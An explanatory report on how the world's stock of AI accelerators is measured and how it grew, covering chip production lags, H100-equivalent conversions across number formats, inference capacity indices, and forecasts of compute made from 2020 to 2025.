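# Projected and realized growth of the world's stock of AI accelerators

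## AI accelerators, shipments and the installed stock

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the massively parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for use in their own data centers. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a flagship Nvidia model costs tens of thousands of dollars. The five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, because the designers rarely publish the numbers.

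Most quantitative forecasts of AI use the world's supply of these chips as an input because it limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. Comparing the forecasts of 2020 to 2025 with what the industry then built can show how far they missed, whether supply limits or surprises in demand explain the gaps, and how much growth to expect after 2030.

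### From wafer to running data center

Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends the layout to a factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Machines there shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a coated disc of silicon 300 millimeters across, called a wafer, and etch the pattern into the material beneath the coating. They repeat this layer by layer, through hundreds of steps. Cutting up the finished wafer gives dozens of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. On the most advanced processes, 15% to 50% of the dies typically fail their tests.

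A logic die needs data very quickly, so it is paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. TSMC joins dies and memory in a single package with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts both on a shared base that carries the wiring between them. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024, has its logic die in the middle and six HBM stacks around it. A failed packaging attempt wastes both the die and the memory.

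Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that logic dies are made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. The HBM must be available when packaging begins, so memory makers also ship it at least 8 weeks before the finished chip ships. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore contain logic dies made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and the wafers TSMC finished in autumn 2025 mostly went into chips shipped in 2026.

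The 16-week figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a later, quarterly version of the same estimates uses 10 weeks for logic, with a range of 8 to 14. It counts from the completed wafer, and 10 weeks fits the remaining steps, which are 1 to 4 weeks of testing and cutting, then about 8 weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests. These figures are industry rules of thumb, and the interval varies by chip, by designer and by how much inventory a company holds.

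A packaged accelerator has to be mounted on a circuit board and installed in a server before it can be used. A server commonly holds eight H100s, and a rack in Nvidia's later Blackwell generation can hold 72 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, Nvidia sells some complete servers, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of them. A chip can therefore count as sold before it is in a server. The server then needs a data center with power and cooling. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 accelerators rated at 1,000 watts each need about 200 megawatts.

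There is no good public data on how long accelerators take to start running after they are sold. In a February 2025 estimate of Nvidia's total computing power, Epoch AI assumed three months and said it based the figure on "loose priors". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained in late 2025 of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because of a lack of powered buildings, TechRadar reported. But the following summer Microsoft (2026) told investors that, in its largest regions, it had cut the time from loading dock to live operation for new GPUs by nearly 50% in a year. If the 16-week figure and Epoch AI's three months are both right, an accelerator starts running almost seven months after its logic die is made.

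### Capacity, shipments, deliveries and stock

Because of these delays, "chip supply" can mean at least four things: what factories can make, what designers deliver in a year, what they have delivered to date, and what is running.

Analysts usually quote manufacturing capacity for packaging, in wafers per month at the end of a year. For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Linear growth between the midpoints of those ranges gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. Epoch AI also shifts the window back 8 weeks to match the chips that shipped in 2025, which gives 580,000 to 625,000. Multiplying the year-end 2025 rate by twelve gives about 840,000, some 40% too high, because the lines were expanding all year.

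Shipments are the accelerators delivered in a given period, counted in chips or in H100-equivalents (H100e), which weight each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. Shipments can fall well short of production. Nvidia reportedly held around 700,000 unsold H200s, an upgraded H100, at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers. Earlier that year, new US export restrictions had left it with another 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a weakened model for the Chinese market. These chips had used wafers, memory and packaging without reaching a customer, so an estimate of shipments based on factory output would have included chips that had not yet shipped and might never ship.

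Cumulative deliveries are the sum of all shipments since some starting date. The 20 million chips above are a cumulative figure based on Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales*. *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are switched on, but the evidence doesn't always allow that. Its estimates for Google reflect chips manufactured. Its estimates for Amazon rest on the company's statement that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or operating.

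The stock of AI accelerators is cumulative deliveries minus the chips that owners have retired, and the installed stock is the part already running. AI companies can train and serve models only with the installed stock, but outsiders can estimate shipments from sales. Nearly every figure for the stock is therefore a sum of estimated shipments, sometimes adjusted for retired chips and the delay between delivery and use.

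### How the stock and the shipments grow apart

The bookkeeping fits in one line:

S(t) = S(t−1)(1 − d) + Q(t)

The stock at the end of year t is S(t) = (1 − d)S(t−1) + Q(t), where d is the share of the previous year's stock that owners retire during the year and Q(t) is the year's shipments. Dividing by S(t−1) gives the growth factor of the stock, (1 − d) + Q(t)/S(t−1). This factor depends on retirements and on the size of this year's shipments relative to the previous year's stock, not relative to last year's shipments, so the stock and the shipments can grow at quite different rates in the same year.

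In the table below, the stock starts at 10 units and loses a tenth to retirement each year. The numbers are invented, but their surge followed by slower growth loosely matches Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

| Year | Shipments | Growth of shipments | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
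|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 24 | 6.0x | 33 | 3.3x |
| 2 | 60 | 2.5x | 90 | 2.7x |
| 3 | 150 | 2.5x | 231 | 2.6x |
| 4 | 375 | 2.5x | 583 | 2.5x |
| 5 | 300 | 0.8x | 824 | 1.4x |

The stock only partly reflects the surge in shipments in year 1. When shipment growth drops from 6x to 2.5x, the stock's growth does not settle at 2.5x until year 4. In year 5, shipments fall by a fifth, but the stock still grows by 41%.

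Sales of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 chips fell from about 2.7 million in 2024 to about 0.7 million in the first ten months of 2025 as buyers moved to Blackwell, according to quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Cumulative deliveries of the two chips still rose from 3.6 million to 4.3 million.

Even specialists confuse shipments with installed stock. In January 2026, Epoch AI wrote that "total available computing capacity" had grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, but it fitted that trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Its February 2025 figure for Nvidia alone, 2.3x a year since 2019, did measure installed stock, excluding retired chips. Comparing the two figures can't show whether growth sped up, because they measure different things, for different sets of companies, over different years.

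### Why old chips weigh so little

Many estimates of the stock leave retirements out altogether, which sounds careless until one works out how little of the total is old. Suppose shipments have grown by a constant factor g every year for a long time. Cumulative deliveries are then this year's shipments plus a shrinking series of earlier ones:

Q + Q/g + Q/g² + … = Q · g/(g − 1)

T years ago, every term in that series was smaller by a factor of g to the power T, so the total was smaller by the same factor. The chips delivered by that date are exactly the ones that are more than T years old today. Their share of cumulative deliveries is therefore

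share older than T years = g^(−T)

At g = 2.5, chips more than two years old make up 16% of all the computing power delivered. Those more than three years old make up 6.4%, and those more than four years old about 2.6%. If every accelerator failed exactly four years after delivery, a tally that ignored retirements would overstate the working stock by less than 3%. Epoch AI used the same reasoning in 2025 to bound the error from counting second-hand chips twice in its data. With growth of 2.3x a year and chips resold after three years, resold chips could account for at most 1/2.3³, or about a twelfth, of the total.

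The formula's accuracy depends on how steady growth is, and g is the growth of computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful than the last, so old chips make up a larger share of units than of H100e. The result is also very sensitive to g. At 1.5x a year, the share older than four years would be 20%, large enough for retirements to matter.

People in the industry disagree about how long accelerators last. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate used a range of 3 to 9 years, based partly on two records of failures. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures for each GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) counted 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one failure per GPU about every 9 years. Both figures are lower bounds on a chip's life because not every failure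 is permanent. Microsoft claims to make data-center equipment last six years, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*. The disagreement hardly affects the growth rate, since Nvidia's total grew 2.3x a year in Epoch AI's model whether the average lifespan was 3 or 9 years.

Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A chip that no longer trains frontier models can still do other work for years before it is retired.

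If accelerators last four years and shipments are flat, d, the share of the stock retired each year, is a quarter. If shipments grow 2.5x a year, d is only about 4%, because the batch reaching the end of its life is so much smaller than the newer ones. Setting d to one over the lifespan therefore greatly overstates retirements when shipments are growing this fast.

The delay before installation has a much larger effect than retirement, though it gets less attention. The same formula applies, with T as a fraction of a year. At g = 2.5, a fifth of all computing power delivered to date is less than three months old, so if chips take three months to come online, the installed stock is 20% below cumulative deliveries. With a six-month delay, it is 37% below. Epoch AI's January 2026 page allows for differences "on the margin" from lags and depreciation. That seems right for depreciation but seems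 to understate the effect of lags. Even so, a 20% error is within the uncertainty Epoch AI gives for most of its individual estimates, about 1.5x in either direction.

A constant delay lowers the level of the installed stock but does not change its growth rate. In Epoch AI's model, delays of one and six months changed the estimated total considerably but kept growth at 2.3x to 2.4x a year. A changing delay does affect growth. If the delay rose from three months to six over a year, deliveries growing at 2.5x a year would produce an installed stock growing at only 2.0x. If it fell from six months to three, the installed stock would grow at 3.1x.

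## Number formats and the H100-equivalent

The growth rates above are in H100e, so they depend on how many H100s each chip counts as. That number is hard to look up because Nvidia publishes several speeds for the same chip. For the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell model, the highest speed relevant to AI is eight times the lowest.

### Bits and sparsity

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and the chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise, but they need less memory and move faster, and the circuits that multiply them take up less silicon. Designers usually build a chip so that halving the bits doubles its speed. Epoch AI counts in 8-bit operations because it understands that 8-bit formats are now common both in training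 at the major labs and in inference (running a finished model). Four bits can distinguish so few values that groups of numbers have to share a scale factor. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share one.

Sparsity can raise the rated speed further. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip multiplications by zero when two of every four weights in a model are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which usually doubles the rated speed. Few models meet this condition, so analysts generally use the dense speed, which excludes skipped multiplications.

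The table below gives Nvidia's ratings in petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ operations per second. The Rubin figures are from January 2026. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in 72-GPU racks, and Nvidia rates the versions in eight-GPU servers 10% lower.

| Chip | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 4-bit, dense | Largest advertised figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | none | 4 (8-bit, sparse) |
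| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 (4-bit, sparse) |
| B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 20 (4-bit, sparse) |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 (4-bit, inference) |

From the H100 to the B200, the highest advertised speed grew fivefold and the 16-bit speed 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of two came from quoting the speed of 4-bit instead of 8-bit operations. A B200 also contains two logic dies, each about as large as the H100's single die, so 16-bit speed per die rose by a quarter. From the H100 to Rubin, the highest advertised speed grew 12.5-fold and the 16-bit speed fourfold.

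Sparse figures can also hide an improvement. The B300 has 1.5 times the dense 4-bit speed of the B200, a gain that Nvidia advertises, as DataCenterNews reported. But sparsity doubles the B200's speed and adds only a third to the B300's, so the two chips have the same sparse rating.

### Two ways to convert

Epoch AI's conversion uses the dense 8-bit speed:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's dense 8-bit speed)

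Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 226,324 A100s for the second quarter of 2022, or about 71,000 H100e at 0.32 each. The weighting matters most for small chips made in large numbers. For the first quarter of 2024, the table lists about 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips, compared with 551,000 of Nvidia's H100s and H200s, but the TPUs count as only 83,000 H100e.

The other common conversion uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. US export controls use TPP to determine which chips they cover. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's formats give different results, its TPP is the highest of them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines an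 H100e as 15,800 TPP.

The next table compares the two conversions with simple 16-bit and 4-bit ratios, all calculated from published speeds. The 4-bit column covers only floating-point formats. For chips without a 4-bit floating-point format, it uses the 8-bit speed, because these chips can store 4-bit numbers but have to convert them before multiplying.

| Chip | 8-bit (Epoch AI) | TPP | 16-bit | 4-bit |
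|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 18 |

For most chips sold before 2025, the H100-equivalent is the same whether measured in 8-bit or 16-bit operations. The TPU v4 is an exception because it runs both at the same speed, while the H100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A TPU v4 is therefore worth 0.14 of an H100 in 8-bit operations and 0.28 in 16-bit operations. Google used the TPU v4 when 16-bit training was standard, so the higher figure is probably fairer for its training work.

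Dean's forecast for Rubin can look too high or too low depending on the number format used. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, or six H100s. Nvidia's 16-bit figure is a third lower, but by TPP Rubin equals almost nine H100s, which makes the forecast too low.

### How far the total moves

The chips in Epoch AI's table up to September 2024 add up to about 5.0 million H100e at 8 bits. Counting at 16 bits instead adds only about 1%, because it doubles the weight of the TPU v4, the TPU v4i and AMD's MI250X. It adds about 4% to the much smaller total at the end of 2022. The true effect on the early stock is larger, because the table omits Google chips from before the last quarter of 2022, including most of the first TPU v4s.

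The choice of chips to include matters more than the number format. Dean counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's, and also required a minimum TPP per square millimeter of die. That excludes the H20, the TPU v5e and Amazon's first-generation chips. In Epoch AI's table, those chips make up about an eighth of all H100e delivered up to September 2024.

Counting at 4 bits instead of 8 changes the estimates from 2025 on. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock, measured in 8-bit H100e, tripled in 2025. Suppose half of the computing power added that year came from Blackwell chips, split evenly between B200s and B300s, and that the earlier stock contained no Blackwells. (The split is invented, and Nvidia had shipped about 200,000 B200s in late 2024, which would lower the result a little.) Counting at 4 bits doubles the weight of the B200s and triples that of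 the B300s. The stock then grows 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and the year-end total is 50% higher.

Rubin will also make the 16-bit and 8-bit counts diverge. If Nvidia replaced each B300 with one Rubin, its shipments in H100-equivalents would grow by a factor of 1.6 at 16 bits, 3.5 at 8 bits and 2.3 at 4 bits. A growth rate for 2026 or 2027 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

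### Memory and the links between chips

Peak arithmetic speed is an upper limit. Chips often spend much of their time waiting for data, and Dean assumes they achieve 40% of the peak. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the shortfall would cancel out of the H100e ratio, but in inference the proportion varies a lot from chip to chip.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's active weights from memory. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, or about 590 operations per byte. But generating a token for one user takes only about two operations per weight, and an 8-bit weight is one byte. Serving a single user would therefore leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. To avoid this, operators serve many requests at once, so the chip can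 use each weight it reads for all of them. Around 300 simultaneous requests would keep an H100 fully busy if it had to read only the weights.

Each request also needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chips have to hold and read. AI agents make this harder because their caches grow large over long tasks with many steps, and they keep returning to the same earlier text. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calls agentic inference "inherently a systems problem" because operators have to move these caches between chips or into slower memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes large differences between agent workloads in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity.

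Memory bandwidth is therefore an obvious alternative unit. Epoch AI multiplies each model's bandwidth by the number of chips shipped, and finds that the total has grown 4.1x a year, compared with the 3.3x a year it reported in January for computing power. Nvidia's specifications show that its newer chips generally have less bandwidth relative to their computing power, although these growth rates seem to suggest the opposite. The A100 has about 6 terabytes per second per H100e, the H100 3.4, the B200 3.2 and Rubin 2.5, with the H200 a partial exception at 4.8. The difference in growth rates may be due more to the period or the counting method than to the chips.

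Counting memory bandwidth corrects some odd results of H100e. The H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 43% more bandwidth than the H100. The weakened H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but has about 1.2 times the bandwidth of an H100. But a count of HBM bandwidth leaves out chips that keep their data in memory on the logic die. A recent Groq chip has no HBM and can move 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a B200. Each chip holds so little data that a large model needs a great many of them.

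### The Inference Performance Index

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, combined arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips in one measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. It estimates how much inference each chip can do on a fixed set of workloads, relative to Nvidia's GB300, which is the B300 as sold in 72-GPU racks. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li puts the GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 on agentic work, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. The GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-GPU server, with the same silicon, because 72 chips instead of eight share fast links. Dividing 25 by 1.9 gives a factor of about 13 between the H100 and the B300 in servers of equal size.

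Several improvements compound, though no single specification improved 25-fold. For example, a hypothetical model's weights might fill 500 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so storing the weights leaves about 18 gigabytes per chip for users' caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 per chip. The GB300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100, but in this example it has 16 times the room for caches. Storing the weights in 4 bits would free more memory.

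The index is a model, but measurements also show gains far above 2.5x. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can serve at once while meeting targets for speed and response time. It found that a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold difference per chip, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The 20x in the title is probably per unit of power, since a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200. SemiAnalysis found in *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* that a B300 at 4 bits gave 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at 8 bits, and noted that this combines the gains from the hardware and the format.

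These ratios depend heavily on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. In a November 2026 benchmark that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Vera Rubin system serving 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second in total, but only 32 per second for each user. With five requests, it produced about 800 per second in total and 161 for each user. A strict speed target can therefore make an older chip look almost useless, while a looser target brings the ratio closer to the ratio of the chips' arithmetic speeds. Output also depends on the rest of the system. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added shared flash storage for caches to an eight-GPU B300 server and got 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour. This may be a favorable case, since WEKA sells such storage, but the gain would not appear in any count of chips.

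In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li applied the index to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year and 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so inference capacity per H100e rose by a factor of about 1.8. Much of that rise could be a one-time effect of replacing old chips with new ones. On Li's figures, a GB300 does about ten times as much agentic work per H100e as an H100. If every other chip did only as much per H100e as the H100, raising the GB300's share of total computing power from 40% to 79% would produce the entire increase. Once nearly all chips are as efficient as the GB300, inference capacity can grow faster than computing power only if newer chips or better software further increase the agentic work done per H100e.

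### Choosing a unit

Arithmetic speed in the format the developer uses is still the best simple measure for estimating the size of training runs. Converting H100e back into operations also requires choosing a format. 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak do about 6 × 10²⁶ operations at 8 bits, but 3 × 10²⁶ at 16 bits. The 16-bit count is more consistent for comparisons that go back to the years of 16-bit training, although it undervalues Rubin for developers who train at lower precision.

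Memory bandwidth and the inference index are better measures than H100e for estimating how many AI agents the world's chips could run. Dean switches from TPP to memory bandwidth when estimating how many AI researchers a leading company could run. The index suits agents better than bandwidth does because it includes memory capacity and the links between chips, but its results hold only for workloads like the ones Li modeled. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compares the growth of inference capacity with demand for tokens, and H100e would be the wrong unit for that comparison too.

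The 8-bit H100e works well for checking forecasts of the stock through 2025. Most of the forecasters thought in terms of arithmetic speed, and switching between 8 and 16 bits changes the total by only a few percent, much less than the 1.5x uncertainty in most of Epoch AI's individual estimates.

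## What forecasters projected between 2020 and 2025

The forecasts made before 2023 project the computing used in the largest single training run, which depends on one developer's budget and the price of computing. They give no figure for the world's future stock of accelerators. Three forecasts from 2024 and 2025 cover the stock: Epoch AI's projection to 2030, Dean's projection to 2027 and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

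### Cotra's biological anchors report, 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected how much computation a developer could buy for one run:

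operations in the largest run = spending on the run × operations per dollar

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning about spending on training runs. Cotra thought a run costing at least $20 million was likely by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She assumed $1 billion for 2025. She based her 2040 estimate on what a company could raise. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and were worth roughly ten times their cash. She thought one of them might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a single project, which made a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars possible. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for the final run, so she estimated $100 billion for the run.

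Spending would have to double about every two years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. In the forecast, it would later level off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling based on the costs of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

The price of computing fell more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. Cotra was reluctant to extrapolate from that decade over a period several times as long, because the faster trend had continued through more than one change of technology. She also expected a one-time gain of about 6x from chips specialized for deep learning, including a factor of 2 from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. In her model, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and the price halves every 2.5 years.

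These inputs imply that the largest run of 2025 uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The size of the largest run then grows 1.87x a year, with a factor of 1.41 from spending and 1.32 from cheaper computing. The calculation doesn't use the number of chips in the world, so it can't provide a forecast of shipments or stock.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) described her estimates as "very much in flux". In the report itself, she called the hardware price forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and she had not interviewed any hardware experts about them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she had spent most of her time on how much computation transformative AI would need.

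### Lohn and Musser on the limits of growth, January 2022

In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long that could last in *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They extended the trend and estimated its cost using Google's rental price for its TPU v3, about $450 for a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

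A training run on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2022 it would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by October 2024 as much as a year of the Apollo program scaled to today's economy, about $450 billion. In June 2026 the cost would have passed the GDP of the United States. Cheaper computing would delay that last date by less than a year, to November 2026 if operations per dollar double every four years, or to May 2027 if they double every two years.

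Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have broken. This forecast is easy to satisfy, because growth of 4x a year would count as a break, as would no growth at all. They did not project how growth would continue after the break, but they expected progress to depend more on algorithms and efficient hardware.

Lohn and Musser estimated the supply of chips, which Cotra had not done. About 123 million GPUs of all kinds shipped in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia made 15% of them, a rate of about 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that 37% of its GPUs, or 28 million a year, went to data centers. Nvidia reportedly had 80% of the market for data-center accelerators, so they put the supply from all manufacturers at about 35 million a year.

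The weak step is converting revenue to units. A data-center GPU costs many times as much as a gaming card, so 37% of revenue corresponds to a far smaller share of the chips. Epoch AI later cited a count of 2.64 million Nvidia data-center GPUs for 2022, about a tenth of Lohn and Musser's figure for the year before. Lohn and Musser said the number did not need to be precise, and for their purpose that is right, because with a doubling every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in supply moves the date at which chips run out by only 11 months. But the 35 million figure is too inaccurate to serve as a baseline for shipments.

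### Cotra's revision and a forecasting tournament, 2022

In August 2022 Cotra raised her figure for operations per dollar in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. She had used Nvidia's V100 as her reference chip, and the A100, released late in 2020, was 2 to 3 times as powerful per dollar. Large companies also paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections raise the figure by a factor of 6 to 13.5. She also thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 had become a little less likely after a sharp market downturn for technology companies.

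Lohn and Musser had estimated that the A100 offered only 5% more performance per dollar than the V100. The disagreement is mostly because they compared the two chips using 32-bit numbers. In the same passage, they noted that lower-precision formats let Nvidia's newest processors train models two to three times faster than those of 2017.

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts took part. About 32 of the superforecasters answered each of the questions that resemble Cotra's inputs. Their median forecasts were much lower than hers:

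| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 years (2025–2040) | 8.4 years (2024–2050) |
| Halving time of the price of computing | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Implied growth of the largest run | 1.87x a year | 1.29x a year |

At the first growth rate, the largest run grows almost 12,000-fold over 15 years, and at the second it grows about 43-fold. According to Hadshar, many of the superforecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. One team reasoned that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. The superforecasters also had to forecast a chip's retail price at release, so the question excluded bulk discounts and savings specific to machine learning, both of which Cotra counted. Faulty data was a worse problem for some of the price forecasts. One team noted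 that five of its eight members had started from it, and that the outdated figures had led forecasters to predict future prices worse than those already achieved.

The superforecasters, like Cotra, were forecasting the largest run and not the stock.

### Chip production enters the forecasts, 2023

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy estimated the size of the largest training run from spending, operations per dollar and better software. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated chip production as a separate step. To estimate the chance that AI would do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043, they multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. They gave a 46% chance that the world "massively" scales up the production of chips and power, assuming the earlier conditions had been met.

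That number mostly reflects uncertainty about how many chips such AI would need. Manufacturing them would be easy if they took around 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if they took a billion. Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity on its two most advanced processes at 2.2 million wafers a year as of early 2024. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would take less than three weeks and a billion would take about 450 years. A probability spread over such a wide range doesn't imply any particular growth rate, so it can't be checked against shipment data from the 2020s.

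In 2023, the press and analysts made much more specific projections. They expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, about three times as many as in 2023, which implies roughly 500,000 to 670,000 for 2023. These projections cover shipments of only one product, and calculating growth in the total stock from them also requires the size of the existing stock, which nobody knew well. Epoch AI estimated the stock at the start of 2024 at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e. Adding 1.5 to 2 million H100s would have increased it by 43% to 133%, before counting any other chips.

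### Epoch AI's projection to 2030, August 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) is also about the largest training run, but its section on chips models the whole stock of accelerators. The computing power used in training had been growing about 4x a year, and the researchers asked whether power, chip manufacturing, data or communication delays within a run would end that growth before 2030.

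They expected the number of GPU dies produced to grow between 30% and 100% a year. The two limits they considered binding were packaging and memory:

- TSMC's CoWoS capacity was to rise from 14,000–15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to 33,000–35,000 at the end of 2024. TSMC had announced further growth of 60% a year through 2026.
- HBM output was to grow two- to threefold from 2023 to 2024, largely because memory makers were converting lines that had made ordinary memory. For the longer run, SK Hynix projected 60% annual growth in demand, and an analyst firm expected production volume to grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028.

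The lower part of the range also reflects chip makers' own forecasts of the market, which Epoch AI adjusted for rising prices. In the model, wafer supply was not a significant constraint by 2030, even with leading-edge capacity growing only 5% to 20% a year. Two million H100s would use about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometer process.

New chips would also get faster, by an average of 44% a year. Production measured in H100e would therefore grow between 1.9x and 2.9x a year, with a middle value of about 2.3x.

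Epoch AI estimated its starting point, the stock at the beginning of 2024, by combining plausible ranges for each group of chips. Between 500,000 and 1.6 million H100s had shipped. Nvidia's data-center revenue was too low for a higher number at $30,000 a chip. Other GPUs added 200,000 to 1 million H100e, and Google's TPUs added 400,000 to 1.4 million. The combined estimate was the 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e mentioned above, measured at 16-bit precision.

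The last step was to estimate the share of the stock that one developer could use for a single training run. Google, the largest owner, held about a third of the stock, and a developer whose training runs keep growing fourfold a year would use around 80% of its chips for training. Together, these figures gave an estimate of 26%, with a range of 16% to 40%.

The median projection was 100 million H100e available for a single training run by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. The median would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Dividing it by 26%, the share of the world's stock available for that run, gives a total stock of about 385 million. Running the model forward gives nearly the same total, with 2.5 million H100e at the start of 2024 growing 2.3x a year to about 390 million at the start of 2030.

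The same work also gives a figure of 100 million H100e for the production needed to keep up the 4x trend, which adds to the confusion. Keeping up the trend would take a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, using almost 20 million H100e. If one developer could get at most 20% of production, the world would have to make close to 100 million. The median projection of available supply was also about 100 million, five times what the largest run would need.

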